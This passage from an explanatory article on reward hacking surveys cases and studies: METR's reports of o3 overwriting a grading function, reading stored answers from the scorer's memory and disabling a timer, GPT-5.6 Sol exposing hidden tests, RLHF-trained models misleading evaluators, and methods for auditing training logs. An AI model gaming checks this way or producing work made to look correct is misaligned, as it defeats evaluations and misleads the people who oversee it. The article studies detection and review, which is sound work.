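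The human players serve as the demonstration. They did what the designer wanted but scored less than the agent, so the reward was at fault. OpenAI also says that the loop scored more than anyone could get by completing the course normally, so the gap wasn't just due to slow players. Knox and colleagues note that many published loopholes involve an agent moving in physical loops to collect the same reward again, which makes repetition one of the easier signs for a reviewer to spot.

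The case of the block-stacking arm is less clear-cut. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm at DeepMind to pick up a Lego brick and put it on another. Runs lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. A reward for the finished stack alone taught the arm nothing, so they added components for earlier stages:

| Stage | Reward |
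|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1.00 |

The full version also had components that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as the arm carried it towards the second. While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues saw the arm flip the brick over instead of lifting it. They traced this to the grasping component, which measured the brick's height from the wrong point. Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the bottom face. When the brick is upside down on the table, its bottom face is about one brick's height up, roughly where it would be if the brick were stacked on the other one. The measured height was therefore about right, although the video showed that the brick was still on the table.

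The demonstration test could miss this fault if the reviewer scored only the whole task. Suppose flipping the brick at step 20 earns the 0.25 for grasping on each of the remaining 130 steps, a total of 32.5. A demonstrator who lifts the brick at step 40 and stacks it at step 80 earns 40 × 0.25 + 70 × 1 = 80. The demonstration scores higher, which seems to point to a learning fault. But a demonstrator who lifts the brick at step 40 and then holds it earns 27.5, less than the flip. Scoring a demonstration of each stage, as well as the whole task, would reveal the faulty component.

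Popov and colleagues describe two other surprises. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it held the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With the rewards in the table, stacking would still have earned far more over a whole run, so by the demonstration test this was a learning fault. The agent would have had to accept a brief drop in reward to discover that stacking earned more. Changing the reward may still be the best repair for a fault like this, for instance by closing the gap between the grasping and stacking rewards. The final policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

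### What METR found in transcripts

For a language-model agent, the reviewer needs the task instructions, the scoring code and the submitted work alongside the conversation, because an isolated action can look innocent, as it did on Commit0 when agents read the version history. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is one of the fullest accounts of such review. METR, which tests what AI models can do, had run OpenAI's o3 on two collections of tasks, HCAST for software work and RE-Bench for AI research.

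In one task, o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. The scoring program calculated the correct answer, ran o3's routine and compared its output with that answer. o3's code searched the scoring program's memory for the finished answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled the step that let the timer measure the real running time, so the routine appeared almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 replaced the function that graded its programs with one that always reported success.

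These hacks were easy to recognise because o3 explained them in comments in its code. METR says recognising others requires familiarity with the task and a careful reading of the code. On RE-Bench, its staff looked for unusually high scores and read those runs by hand. They found hacks in three groups of tasks, then read every run in those groups and found many more, because many attempts at hacking had failed and so hadn't earned unusually high scores. On HCAST, where scores can't exceed 1, they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to flag suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people made the final decision.

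METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies about 30% of runs, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the agent could read the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder.

The true rates may be higher. METR tried both search methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Looking for high scores found three hacks and the model judge found four, with two in common, so there were at least five. If the methods missed hacks independently, the usual estimate of the total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. These numbers are small, and both methods could easily miss a subtle hack that earned an ordinary score.

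METR also tested whether o3 had misunderstood what people wanted. After o3 planned the hack of the graphics routine, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On some other tasks, though, it consistently said that its hack was what the user wanted. METR then added various instructions to the prompt for one task and ran each version 20 times. According to the table in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3 hacked in 16 runs with the original prompt and 19 when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the clearer instruction helped. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real research, o3 still hacked in 14 runs.

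o3 was not trained on these scores, so METR was not observing a faulty training reward directly. It treats the hacks as evidence that o3 was rewarded for similar behaviour during training, in environments that were presumably like METR's tests. A developer who sees such a transcript can examine those environments, which an outside evaluator usually can't do.

The demonstration test also works for transcripts, but when a grader gives only 0 or 1, it has to compare average returns, because an honest fix and a hack that both pass get the same return. If honest attempts pass 30% of the time and the hack always passes, their expected returns are 0.3 and 1, and training will favour the hack.

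### Hack or legitimate shortcut?

An unexpected solution isn't necessarily a hack. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped brick with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts, but it helped win the game, which was what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad.

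A reviewer can ask whether the graphics routine would still be fast without the grader, as a clever algorithm would be. According to comments in o3's code, the routine runs a real calculation when it can't find a stored answer. Without the grader, it would therefore lose its speed, which was the point of the task.

METR found two other tasks harder to classify. In one, o3 often wrongly assumed that it could access stored answers to some programming problems, and wrote code to read them. METR counted these failed attempts as reward hacking because they looked like a habit from training. The other task allowed only a few mathematical operations. Models often used forbidden ones and got very high scores because the grader didn't always detect them. METR excluded this task because the models might just have forgotten the rule.

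The definition in METR's later work would arguably reverse both decisions. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it defined cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Searching for answers that don't exist doesn't improve a score, but using forbidden operations does, whether or not the model remembered the rule. The later definition is more useful for checking a reward, because training reinforces whatever scores well, regardless of why the agent did it. The earlier approach is better at catching habits an agent brings from previous training.

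This choice can change the result of an entire evaluation. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes METR's attempt to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had run in the same test software. In one task, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests.

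| How METR counted runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Counting a hack as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the runs with hacks left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the general trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication,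 but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

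## Where human judgement fails

The procedure in the last section depends on reviewers recognising unwanted behaviour. They can fail to do so because the recording leaves out important information, bad work looks good, reviewers want different things, or the task is too hard for them to judge. A remedy for one of these causes may not help with another.

The human study in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured several of these problems on simulated robots. Two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips from 22 tasks. Each clip showed one run of a trained policy, and the simulator supplied a benchmark score for that run. The clips played in a loop, and the raters could pause but not rewind them. They gave 282 ratings, not counting repeat showings, so most clips had only one rater.

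### When the recording hides the outcome

The table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both scaled from 0 to 1. The correlation is 1 if the clips are in the same order by rating as by score, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Tasks | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm handling objects) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
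| Gym MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax (robot arm caring for a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench (humanoid walking or crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

The raters did well on Meta-World, where the arm does tasks like opening a drawer and a viewer can see whether it is open. On Assistax, their ratings averaged almost twice the benchmark score. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place. The benchmark counted only the time when the tool was touching the right place with acceptable force. The scratching robot that pressed with more than 3,000 newtons is an extreme case, and it did score poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to reflect human preferences.

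HumanoidBench has the lowest correlation for a different reason. Its score in this study was the environment's own reward, which favours an upright posture and forward movement, and the raters didn't regard much of what they saw as walking or crawling. Nine of 67 policies passed the 75% mark on this reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Here the raters were probably right and the score was wrong. The ratings were also nearly all low, which leaves little variation to correlate with the score. A low correlation alone therefore doesn't show whether to distrust the reviewers or the metric. The intervals are also wide, and the one for Assistax, which covers only five tasks, runs from no relationship to a strong one.

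One possible remedy is to give reviewers a readout of the quantity they can't see, such as a graph of contact force or the robot's speed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving model judges this kind of information. Its human raters had only the video and the task description, so the study didn't measure how much a readout would help a person.

Reviewers also need a way to say that they can't tell. The two raters flagged clips as impossible to judge 13 times, while the paper's model judge scored even the clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. Some task descriptions were also inaccurate, which can lead a careful reviewer to approve the wrong behaviour.

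The best-known case of a hidden outcome is the simulated hand that hovered in front of an object instead of grasping it. It came from work on learning rewards from human judgements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people with no special expertise compared pairs of short clips, and the agent trained on a reward model fitted to their choices. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it complex new movements.

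When an agent's reward is learned from human judgements, a mistaken judgement becomes part of the reward. In an example from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), evaluators thought a hovering robot hand was holding an object and approved, so the agent learned to hover. According to OpenAI, the researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. OpenAI gives no error rates from before and after the change, and the researchers added the lines only after someone had noticed the trick.

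### How training comes to reward appearances

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out in general what happens when reviewers see only part of what an agent does. Let G(τ) be the true return of a trajectory τ, which the reviewer would give it if they knew everything. The reviewer sees only some observation o, such as a video or a log, and has to guess which trajectory produced it. If B(τ′ | o) is the probability they give to each possibility, the value they infer is

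$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o)\,G(\tau')$$

A reward learned from this reviewer's comparisons approaches $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of G. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the result already assumes unlimited comparisons.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software while a reviewer reads the log. The installation works half the time. A success is worth 10 and a failure with an error message is worth −5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −7 because the user discovers it later. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent never tried, which is worth 0, and a 20% chance that it hid a failure. The reviewer therefore values an empty log at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−7) = −1.4.

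| What the agent does | True expected return | Expected return as the reviewer sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and leaves errors visible | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Doesn't install | 0 | −1.4 |

Hiding errors is worse for the user but looks best to the reviewer, so training favours it. The reviewer does suspect that an empty log hides errors, but would have to think this more than 5/7 (about 71%) likely before training stopped favouring hiding errors.

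Suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose another program, with the same odds and values, prints nothing when it installs successfully and an error message when it fails. The agent can switch on a long, detailed log, which reduces the value of a success from 10 to 8 because the user has to read through it. A trusting reviewer takes silence to mean success 90% of the time, and a suspicious one 10% of the time. Otherwise, both assume the agent did nothing.

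| What the agent does | True expected return | As the trusting reviewer sees it | As the suspicious reviewer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with the normal log | 2.5 | 2 | −2 |
| Installs with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Doesn't install | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The agent learns to do nothing if the reviewer takes a silent log as a sign of success, and to produce long logs if the reviewer is suspicious of silence. A normal installation never looks best, however trusting the reviewer is, because doing nothing is just as silent as a successful installation and can't produce an error message. Printing a one-line message after each successful installation would fix this, since silence would then mean that the agent hadn't installed anything.

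Lang and colleagues call the two faults *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. An agent guilty of deceptive inflation looks better because reviewers overestimate it more. An agent guilty of overjustification does worse work in order to be underestimated less. ("Deceptive" refers to the effect on the reviewer and doesn't imply that the agent intends it.) If $\bar{E}^{+}$ is a policy's average overestimate and $\bar{E}^{-}$ its average underestimate, then

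$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{obs}}] = \mathbb{E}[G] + \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$$

If the policy that looks best is not the one that is best, it has a higher apparent value but a lower $\mathbb{E}[G]$ than the best policy, so its overestimate must be larger or its underestimate smaller. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two faults must occur whenever the same events always produce the same observation.

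The theorem is about training on human judgements, but a reviewer who watches several finished policies and approves the best-looking one is also selecting for $G_{\text{obs}}$. This selection pressure is weaker because the reviewer chooses among a few candidates, whereas training searches through many.

If the learning software knows what reviewers believe when they see each observation, it can try to correct for their limited view. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated reviewers in four versions of the two installation examples. Software that ignored the reviewers' limited view never found the best policy, while software that allowed for it succeeded in three versions, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The failure came from the error-hiding example, where a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the software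 cannot learn from the reviewers' choices how much they would object to the suppression.

In practice nobody knows a reviewer's beliefs about every possible trajectory. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose describing beliefs by a few features instead, such as "the hand is holding the ball". If the reviewer were known to believe this, the software could treat their approval as favouring grasping, not hovering in front of the camera. The proposal is theoretical, and they acknowledge that nobody has a full list of the features a person uses. Until someone tests it on real reviewers, showing reviewers more of the trajectory seems safer. Lang and colleagues also mention combining many cheap reviews with a few expensive ones in which the reviewer sees everything.

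### When wrong work looks right

Sometimes the evidence of a fault is in front of the reviewer, who still accepts the work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes this more common. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that Christiano and colleagues used.)

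One task was answering questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and an evaluator who had the passage was given three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The other task was writing programs. Evaluators had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people for the questions, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students with programming experience for the code. They sampled 250 problems for each task and had evaluators judge the model's work from before and after training, without telling them which version they were seeing.

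The reward during training came from software that imitated human judgement. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests each, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of the dataset's tests, of which there are about 34 per problem.

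| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the work after training, although it was hardly more often correct. In the first row, they did worse than chance. They weren't trying less hard, since those judging answers used their full three minutes before and after training, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the setting, the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators. The result for programs was barely significant (p = 0.049), with only ten evaluators.

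The trained models had become better at passing the checks people make. When answering questions, they made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators found them hard to read and relied on tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's. But the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the original model's failed the first one.

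Later work has cast doubt on whether this training was typical. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the training code and found that it cut the passages so short that the model could rarely have worked out the answer. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. When the researchers ran the code, the trained model picked the same letter in about 98% of its answers. Counting how often the model chose each answer, like the action counts described earlier, would have revealed that something was wrong.

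Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward model with a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text. But when they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance without the telltale pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. The choice of model or the prompting must therefore have mattered too. For the programming task, they found that the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. They didn't retrain that model.

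Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the restrictions were deliberate, because real evaluators also work with limited information. But the published paper doesn't mention the restrictions, and Chandna and colleagues regard them as major bugs. This is a strong objection to the claim that standard training produces misleading models. It matters less for the experiment's findings about reviewers, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part and found no fault in it. A reward model that can't see the passage gives a misspecified reward, and a developer could build one by accident. The human evaluators could see the passage and still accepted 65–70% of the resulting wrong answers.

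Even before this training, evaluators accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs. Some would probably have caught more with more time. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had produced the correct answers, so the questions were within human ability. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so the experiment doesn't show how much extra time would help.

### When reviewers disagree

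If two people rate the same clip differently, at least one of the ratings doesn't reflect what the designer wanted. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters scored a small number of the same clips, and each also rated some clips twice without being told they were repeats.

| Comparison | Pairs of ratings | Correlation | Exactly the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, same rater twice | 19 | 0.91 | 84% |
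| Completion, two raters | 24 | 0.83 | 42% |
| Naturalness, same rater twice | 16 | 0.71 | 62% |
| Naturalness, two raters | 17 | 0.54 | 53% |

The paper concludes that people agree more about whether a robot did the task than about whether it did it naturally. That is plausible, but the correlations come from 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness, and their approximate 95% intervals overlap considerably (about 0.64 to 0.92 for completion and 0.08 to 0.81 for naturalness). The raters also gave exactly the same score more often for naturalness than for completion. Part of the disagreement about naturalness comes from individual raters scoring the same clip differently when it was shown again.

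How much the raters agreed also depended on the robot. On HumanoidBench, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident about all 73. They were highly confident about only 60% of their naturalness ratings on Meta-World and 47% on Assistax. Most people know what walking looks like, but have no firm expectations about how a robot arm should push a peg into a hole.

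Two raters are enough to show that a high-scoring policy can behave absurdly. Anyone who watches the humanoid can see it flailing, and the paper predicts that most people would agree. But two raters can't show how often reviewers in general would miss a fault, or how much a wider group would disagree. These two had also worked on the same project and knew what the study was for, so they may well have agreed more than two strangers would.

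Averaging several reviewers reduces the effect of individual quirks. If single raters correlate at r, the average of k raters should correlate with the average of another k at roughly

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

For r = 0.54 and k = 4, this gives 0.82. So it would take about four raters to judge naturalness as consistently as one rater judges completion, if the small sample is a reliable guide.

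Reviewers can agree with one another and still be wrong. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the correctness of the programs. The evaluators tended to try similar simple tests, so they would have missed many of the same bugs. Averaging verdicts from more evaluators would have made the results more consistent without exposing those bugs. Ten people watching the simulated hand through the same camera might likewise all have believed it was grasping the object. A second reviewer is more useful with a different view or a different kind of test.

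The robot study tentatively suggests having a second reviewer check every rating that isn't marked as highly confident, rather than saving time by checking only the least confident ones. On average, high-confidence completion ratings were 0.19 away from the benchmark score, medium-confidence ones 0.32 and low-confidence ones 0.27, though these differences are uncertain and the benchmark itself is faulty in places. Checking these ratings may still miss errors when the behaviour has been optimised to convince people. After the approval training, evaluators accepted more wrong answers to the reading questions with complete confidence.

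### When the work is beyond the reviewer

Lang and Forré distinguish between a reviewer who can't see a trajectory and one who sees all of it but lacks the competence to judge it. Their example of the second is a proposed proof of a mathematical conjecture. The reviewer can read every line but may not be able to tell whether the argument is correct, and another camera or a longer log won't help.

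A specialist might, and METR found that some hacks are recognisable only to someone familiar with the task. But experience didn't protect the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study, who misjudged 31.3% of programs even before the training. Wen and colleagues didn't compare more and less skilled evaluators, so it is unclear how much worse a novice would have done. Expertise is also little use against a missing observation. The two robot raters knew their tasks better than almost anyone, yet their ratings on Assistax were far above the benchmark scores. (Experts also make mistakes when they write rewards, which a later section covers.)

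The other common proposal is to give reviewers a model as an assistant. Three recent studies tested this with people who judged individual items rather than reviewed a trained agent's behaviour, and all three found a similar weakness.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether sentences were factually correct. When they saw a model's verdict, evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided people on the sentences the model got wrong (p < 0.001). Showing them two model-written arguments for opposite verdicts avoided this, as did showing only search results. But neither helped on the sentences the model got right, so people may have ignored the arguments and search results.

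*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 items on which confidence was low, where a human opinion should be most valuable. The model was wrong on 76 of them. One form of help, called Top-2, showed people the model's outputs directly. It raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points on the others, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.213). The average gain across all items was about 10 points, but most of it came from the items the model had got right. On those same items, help based on subtasks did 25.1 points worse than Top-2, and so worse than no help.

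*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the three studies, with 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight datasets of safety-relevant tasks. People and models often made different mistakes, so combining their judgements could in principle be more accurate than using either alone. However, with the kinds of assistance tested, people corrected the model's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. Automatically combining human and model judgements was, on average, only slightly more accurate than using the better of the two.

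An AI assistant that screens trajectories can make reviewers worse at finding the hacks it misses. This is a serious drawback when looking for faults in a reward, because finding those hacks is the reviewer's main contribution. A team that introduces an assistant should therefore measure its reviewers on known hacks that the assistant fails to flag. Suppose a test set has 100 hacks, of which the assistant flags 80. Reviewers working alone catch 60 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20, or 70 in total. With the assistant, they catch 78 of the 80 and 4 of the 20, or 82 in total. Their overall score improves, but they now miss 16 of the 20 hacks the assistant didn't flag, up from 10.

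## Automated auditing compared with human review

Developers turn to automated auditing when they have more behaviour than people can read. Some auditors are agents that search a whole training log for the point where behaviour changed. Others are model judges, which read one transcript or a small group and decide whether the agent cheated. Developers can also train one model to exploit a reward and another to recognise the exploits. (The detectors described earlier, which compare a policy's actions with a trusted policy's, are a simpler kind.)

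To measure how well an auditor detects reward hacking, researchers need cases where they know whether and when it occurred. Ordinary training runs rarely provide them, because nobody knows exactly when reward hacking started, or sometimes whether it occurred.

### A training run with a known fault

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by adding the fault themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, trains a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write answers that a larger model scores against a rubric. Another judge looks for one particular feature in each answer, such as a sentence praising the answer itself, and adds a bonus if it finds one:

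$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. An answer worth 0.6 on the rubric gets 1.1 if it contains self-praise. The model trains on the biased score, while the researchers keep the clean score as a task metric.

The researchers tested four biases: for particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a three-part layout. They tried each on two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (answering medical questions). Six of the eight combinations led to reward hacking. The model didn't learn to use warm closings on VerInstruct or the three-part layout on HealthBench, probably because it rarely wrote that way to begin with.

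Two measures show when hacking began. The *reward gap* at training step t is the average difference between the two scores over the $N_t$ answers from that step:

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\big(J_{\text{biased}}(t,i) - J_{\text{clean}}(t,i)\big)$$

Since an answer gets either the whole bonus or none of it, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of the answers earned it. *Shortcut prevalence* is the percentage of high-scoring answers that contain the feature:

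$$M(t) = \frac{100}{|H_t|}\sum_{i \in H_t} c(i)$$

$H_t$ is the set of answers with a biased score of at least 0.99, and c(i) is 1 if fixed text rules find the feature in answer i. An answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to enter this set, so shortcuts tend to be more common there than among all answers. A reviewer who reads the highest-scoring answers should therefore notice the fault sooner.

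By this definition, hacking starts at the first step where both measures, averaged over five steps, exceed their thresholds. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so Wang and colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and prevalences of 15% to 30%. They use the most common onset as the reference, and the earliest and latest onsets as the bounds of an interval around it.

The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. Hacking tended to start sooner when the feature was more strongly associated with successful answers early in training. For the three biases that started first, successful and unsuccessful answers were about equally likely to have the feature. Self-praise was much less common in successful answers, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it on either dataset. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but they show why an audit that finds no hacking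 at step 300 may not remain valid for the rest of the run.

The hacking also lowered the model's HealthBench score, which was 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. The clean score is only a model's judgement. Two of the researchers scored answers from 24 steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

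### An agent that searches the log

Wang and colleagues used these runs to test a log-reading agent, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent. It has access to the training step, prompt, answer, total score and rubric, but not the clean score or the bonus. It has tools for reading answers, calculating statistics, running its own Python code and tracking hypotheses. In a typical successful search, it compares early and late answers, hypothesises a shortcut, counts how often it appears at steps in between and then narrows the range of steps.

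The study compared the auditor with Claude Code, a general coding agent, which received the same log and wrote its own analysis scripts. It also tested a monitor that reads three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judges each step separately. All three auditors in the table use the same language model, Qwen3.5-plus.

| Bias and dataset | Reference onset (interval) | Log-reading agent | General coding agent | Step-by-step monitor |
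|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| Particular words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Three-part layout, instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Particular words, medical | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | No alert |
| Warm closing, medical | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | No alert |
| Self-praise, medical | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | No alert |
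| Total error in steps | – | 120 | 198 | 217 over three runs |

The log-reading agent was off by 120 steps in total, but 82 of them came from the layout run. Hacking grew gradually in that run, and the agent's estimate fell within the interval. Its total error was 11 steps when measured from the nearest edge of each interval.

The log-reading agent's advantage over the general coding agent is less secure. On the run with particular words in the instruction task, the log-reading agent was off by 16 steps and the general agent by 104. On the other five runs combined, the general agent was slightly closer to the reference onsets, with a total error of 94 steps against 104. If error is measured from the intervals instead, the log-reading agent was closer on those five runs, with a total error of 11 steps against 21. Claude Code did worse overall with Anthropic's own models, and its total errors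 ranged from 269 to 420 steps.

The step-by-step monitor missed all three medical runs. An answer that ends by inviting the reader to "feel free" to ask more looks polite, and the fault becomes visible only when nearly every answer ends that way. The monitor raised an alert on self-praise in the instruction task, but 146 steps too early, so something else may have triggered the alert. When shown the scores, the monitor still missed the same three runs, and its error on the others rose to 300 steps.

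All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a clean run. Testing it on runs from the two combinations that never led to hacking would have been an obvious way to find out.

The agent can also find when a fault began but misidentify the fault. A version using another Qwen model put the start of self-praise in the medical run at step 459, one step from the reference, but labelled it as a formatting template. Both versions described the warm closings as padding or wordiness. A designer who relied on these labels might penalise long answers and leave the bonus for warm closings in place.

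### The same search by hand

In an earlier trial, an agent using a different model compared little more than the first and last checkpoints. It recognised the hacking but dated its onset to step 631, where the hacking was already obvious, rather than the reference onset of step 116. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent can be confident in such a mistake. The main agent made similar errors on several runs when it was allowed very few tool calls.

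They suggest that a person auditing a run should do what the successful searches did:

1. Identify a candidate shortcut.
2. Measure how common it is at a few widely spaced checkpoints.
3. Find the stretch of training where it rises.
4. Read more densely around the start of that rise.

A convincing report would then show that the shortcut was rare or weak beforehand, rose sharply, and continued to earn reward afterwards.

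Suppose a run has 600 steps, and a reviewer suspects that the model has learned to praise its own answers. They read 20 high-scoring answers at step 0 and at every hundredth step after that, and find self-praise in 0, 1, 2, 15, 20, 20 and 20 of them. The sharpest rise is between steps 200 and 300, so they read another 20 answers at each of steps 220, 240, 260 and 280. This takes 220 answers in total, whereas reading 20 at every step would take about 12,000. The counts are approximate. If 20% of answers contain self-praise, a sample of 20 will usually include between one and eight of them. If the self-praise is a fixed phrase, a text search could check every answer in the log for it.

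Wang and colleagues didn't test this workflow on people, but five of them labelled 120 answers from four runs without knowing the training step or the reward. They marked the shortcut in each answer as absent, emerging or dominant. Pairs of labellers agreed 85% of the time on average. The five weren't unanimous on 35 answers, and for 34 of those they used only neighbouring labels. But the instructions named the shortcut, so the exercise shows that people can consistently recognise a known fault, not that they would have discovered it.

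### Model judges on labelled transcripts

Most tests of model judges give the judge a transcript and ask whether it contains reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of eleven public datasets into a benchmark of 92,761 rows and keeps the original labels, which came from human reviewers, fixed rules or other model judges. Where another model supplied the label, a correct answer only means that the two models agree.

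The main test used 5,021 items from six of the datasets. Each item has a task and one response, which may be a short answer or a long series of tool calls. Six fairly cheap models judged the items without special training. The table leaves out Grok 4.1 Fast because its provider withdrew it before the test was complete.

| Judge | Accuracy | AUROC | Clean items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 93.1% | 96.2% | 3.5% |
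| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.4% | 96.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.1% | 89.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 75.3% | 81.7% | 35.3% |

The best scores are impressive, but they depend on the mix of items. On the two datasets of multi-turn tool use, the top four judges in the table were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the rest, and the share of hacks they caught was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. These datasets differ from the others in their tasks, kinds of hack and labelling, so Quan and colleagues don't claim that tool use caused the drop. They also excluded transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about the longest agent runs.

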